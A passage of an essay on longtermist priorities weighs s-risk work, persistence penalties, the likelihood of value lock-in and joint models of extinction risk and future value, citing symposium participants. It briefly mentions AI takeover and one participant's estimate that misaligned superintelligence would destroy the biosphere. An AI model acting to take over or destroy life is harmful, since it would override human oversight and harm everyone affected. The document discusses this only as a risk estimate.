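| Share of the danger that the same money removes | 10 | 3 |
| Value difference per year | 10 | 10 |
| Expected duration | 0.11 | 1 |
| Overall value | 1.1 | 1.5 |

Here the norm makes up for its ninefold penalty because the danger is severe and money spent on s-risks removes a larger share of the danger than money spent on extinction does. With the 83-fold penalty, the campaign would be worth 0.12. With the ninefold penalty but equal shares, the campaign would be worth 0.11 and preventing the regime 0.5, so even work with no persistence penalty can be a worse use of money than extinction prevention.

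S-risks may be unlikely. Tyler John, an AI researcher and philanthropic adviser who took part in the symposium, gives them less priority because he expects suffering to be a very small part of what future people do with their energy. But he is uneasy about this, because a future that maximised suffering sounds awful to him, while one that maximised pleasure doesn't move him much.

On some moral views, the severity of suffering would outweigh any plausible persistence penalty. MacAskill and Assadi consider a view on which a happy solar system is close to the best possible future, but suffering can get worse without limit. With about 10²² star systems within reach, the worst future would then be more than 10²² times as bad as the best one is good. Any chance of the worst future above one in 10²² would make human survival bad in expectation. They present this as a difficulty for the view, and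 it is also an extreme case of relying on improbable outcomes.

It is especially hard to judge how far funding can reduce the danger. Forethought concedes this in a newsletter about the broader project of improving the futures in which humanity survives, writing that "if the argument falls down, it falls down here." MacAskill is fairly optimistic, pointing out that work on AI takeover and engineered pathogens looked intractable a decade ago, when there were almost no organisations to fund. One reader of the newsletter doubts that this precedent helps, and asks whether that work has made anyone safer. The growth of a field is certainly weaker evidence that funding can reduce the danger than a fall in the risk would be.

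MacAskill is more confident that such work will stay neglected. The United States government values preventing one death at around $10 million, which implies that the country should be willing to pay more than $1 trillion to cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills all Americans by 0.1 percentage points. He doesn't expect it to spend that much, but he thinks there is a large latent demand for safety. Other participants replied that officials designed the $10 million value for comparing much smaller projects and that it is weak evidence of what the public wants.

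In the discussion under Hutchinson's essay, MacAskill guesses that the effective altruism and AI safety communities put ten to a hundred times as much money and labour, adjusted for quality, into AI safety as into preventing AI-enabled concentrations of human power. If an extra dollar does ten times as much good in a field with a tenth of the money, a gap of that size would cancel a ninefold persistence penalty. But returns might not diminish in that proportion, and a neglected field may have few good projects.

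Backfire can do more than reduce the value of a campaign, because persistence also magnifies mistakes. Suppose a norm has an 80% chance of being beneficial, with an expected duration of 1,108 years, and a 20% chance of doing equal harm each year. If the harmful version is no more durable than the good one, 60% of the campaign's value remains. But if people with power have reasons to entrench the harmful version, it might have an expected duration of 5,060 years. The result is then

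0.8 × 1,108 − 0.2 × 5,060 ≈ −126

and the campaign does more harm than good, even though it usually succeeds. Extinction prevention isn't exempt from this problem. *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction* argues that it too could have negative expected value.

### How likely is lock-in?

The chance that a norm has a lasting effect depends heavily on the chance of a lock-in. Andreas Mogensen questioned MacAskill about this at the symposium on 17 March 2025. Mogensen said that extinction is lasting, and that survival would be too if humanity got through a dangerous period and became safe. The effects of attempts to improve values and institutions seemed to him far more likely to fade, unless a lock-in preserved them. He asked whether the case for improving the future therefore depends on significant confidence that a lock-in will happen soon.

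MacAskill replied that he considers lock-in "quite a bit more likely" than extinction before 2100. He had in mind lock-in through institutions enforced by artificial general intelligence or through star systems that are easy to defend. Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction is at least as likely, though he said he hadn't thought about it much and that the answer might depend on what counts as lock-in.

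It also depends on what counts as extinction. MacAskill defines it as an event after which no intelligent life from Earth has a future, so an AI takeover that leaves a thriving AI civilisation doesn't qualify. Fin Moorhouse, who works with him, uses a similar definition. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a global halt to advanced AI development, doubts that an AI successor would count as life or matter morally. The table gives their estimates from the symposium and two that MacAskill made under Hutchinson's essay in May 2026.

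| Event this century | Estimate | Who |
|---|---|---|
| A point of no return for all intelligent life from Earth | 1–5% | MacAskill, 2025 |
| Extinction of all intelligent life from Earth, including AI | Well under 1% | Moorhouse, 2025 |
| Misaligned superintelligence destroys the biosphere, if no global moratorium prevents it | About 90% | Colbourn, 2025 |
| An event that stops life from Earth ever spreading to the stars | Under 1% | MacAskill, 2026 |
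| An event that meaningfully changes the long-term value of civilisation from Earth | Over 50% | MacAskill, 2026 |

MacAskill's low figures for extinction rest partly on his view that technological life would probably evolve again if a pandemic killed all humans. Mogensen finds it reasonably plausible that it wouldn't, because evolution may not tend to repeat the kind of culture that lets humans accumulate technology. On that view, an engineered pandemic might be the main way intelligent life from Earth could end.

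The 50% figure covers every event that changes the future's value, whether or not anyone could foresee the direction of the change, so it is not an estimate of *p* for any particular campaign. MacAskill accepts that the chance of a predictable change is lower, though not by enough to alter his conclusion. For s-risk work, the event must also affect how much suffering there is, and the campaign must affect the event.

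The same applies to his estimate, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, that the variance of the future's value will fall by a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible values are spread around their average. Suppose the future will be worth either 1 or −1, with equal probability. A one-in-three chance that this century settles the matter completely would reduce the expected variance by a third. Events that were certain to move the odds to about 79% one way or the other, without settling the matter, would reduce it by the same amount. In the second case, early work would have plenty of influence without any lock-in in the strict sense.

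In *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, a short summary of that essay, MacAskill says he is "not very confident" that events that lead to lock-in will occur. He thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid AI-driven progress in AI, will begin within ten years.

### Persistence scepticism

MacAskill and Assadi point out in *Beyond Existential Risk* that persistence sceptics, who think that only extinction has lasting effects, have no reason to work on AI alignment for the sake of the far future, because an AI takeover would still leave a civilisation that originated with humans.

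A consistent sceptic could accept this. MacAskill and Assadi's reply relies on their estimate that lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. That estimate rests on arguments about what AI and space settlement would make possible, and a sceptic may find those arguments speculative.

Alexandrie and Eden (2025), in *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, also challenge the special status of extinction, using the example of a nuclear war that kills half the world's population and destroys half its buildings and machines. Each survivor would have as much capital to work with as before, so in standard economic models wages would stay the same and people would have as many children as they would have had anyway. The population would then permanently be half as large as it would otherwise have been. In proportion to the immediate loss, the war's lasting effect would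 be as large as extinction's.

The result fails if scarce land or energy limits the population, because each survivor would then have more of it and the population would recover. It also assumes that today's economic models of family size will always hold. Even if the result is right, it is about population size and gives no reason to think that a protective norm would last. But someone who says that only extinction has permanent effects needs to explain why the result is wrong.

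Hutchinson remains torn about how likely lock-in is. She writes that immortal rulers could make it easier, but that new technology has often upset the balance of power and advanced AI will bring an unusual amount of new technology. She also wonders whether to trust her intuitions, since they were formed in a world very different from the one superintelligence would create. In a comment on her essay, Oscar Delaney suggested that the first missions to other galaxies could lock in their founders' values. She replied that later, faster probes might overtake them. Rapid technological progress before the first launch would weaken her reply, because it would leave less room for later probes to be faster.

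Karnofsky's *Weak point in "most important century"* distinguishes three kinds of long-run future: one that people deliberately lock in, one that competition shapes in predictable ways, and one that never stops changing. Early campaigners have the best chance of a lasting effect in the first kind. In the second, competition might lead to the same result whatever they did. Someone who considers the three equally likely should therefore start with a *p* of no more than about a third, then lower it to account for the chance that the campaign fails to influence what gets locked in.

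In *On the prospects of longtermism*, Persson and Savulescu (2024) agree that values could lock in, but doubt that concern for the distant future would be among them as long as people remain partial to themselves and those close to them. They think changing this partiality would take moral enhancement. If they are right, a high chance of lock-in makes spreading impartial concern a less promising strategy. It is a stronger reason to prevent the worst lock-ins, since that may not require most people to become impartial.

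### Modelling risk and value together

Disputes like these are hard to settle when people assess survival and the quality of the future with separate models. Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* puts both on one graph of how much value humanity produces at each moment. Preventing extinction keeps the curve from ending early, and a better institution raises it. Either way, the benefit is the area between the old curve and the new one, so a reform that soon lapses adds area only for the short time it lasts.

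MacAskill and Assadi use a simpler formula, which also works for extinction. Let P be the probability of survival and K the average value of the futures in which humanity survives, including any with terrible suffering. Extinction has a value of zero. If an action changes P₀ to P₁ and K₀ to K₁, its total benefit is

(P₁ − P₀)K₀ + P₁(K₁ − K₀)

The first part is the gain from making survival more likely, and the second is the gain from making the future better if we survive. Suppose P₀ is 0.9 and K₀ is 1. A norm that would raise K by 0.01 if its effect lasted, but has only a 10% chance of lasting, raises K by 0.001 on average, ignoring its short-term benefits. The expected benefit is 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0009, the same as from raising the chance of survival by 0.09 percentage points. If the chance of survival were only 10%, as Colbourn's estimate would suggest, the norm would be worth a ninth as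 much. Colbourn adds that if extinction is near, efforts to change values won't have time to work.

During the EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* (2025), the research group Rethink Priorities proposed a fuller model. Its earlier work, including *How bad would human extinction be?*, estimated the value of reducing extinction risk but left out efforts to improve the future if humanity survives. The group proposed a model in which a project could change both the risk of extinction and the growth of value over time, and which would track how long each change lasts. The group would then account for cost, the chance of success and the chance of backfire.

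A joint model can show trade-offs like the one in the earlier example of a strong world government. Rethink Priorities imagines a world dictatorship that might be better at surviving the coming decades but worse at helping people flourish. In a model that included only survival, the dictatorship would count as an improvement.

The proposal described how the model would work but gave no results. One commenter asked how anybody could choose its inputs when even the next few decades are so hard to predict. Rethink Priorities intends people to vary the inputs and see which ones change the answer. In the example of the norm, lowering the chance of a lasting effect from 10% to 1% would cut the benefit from 0.0009 to 0.00009, so a funder would learn more from studying that chance than from refining the estimated chance of survival, which is already close to 90%.
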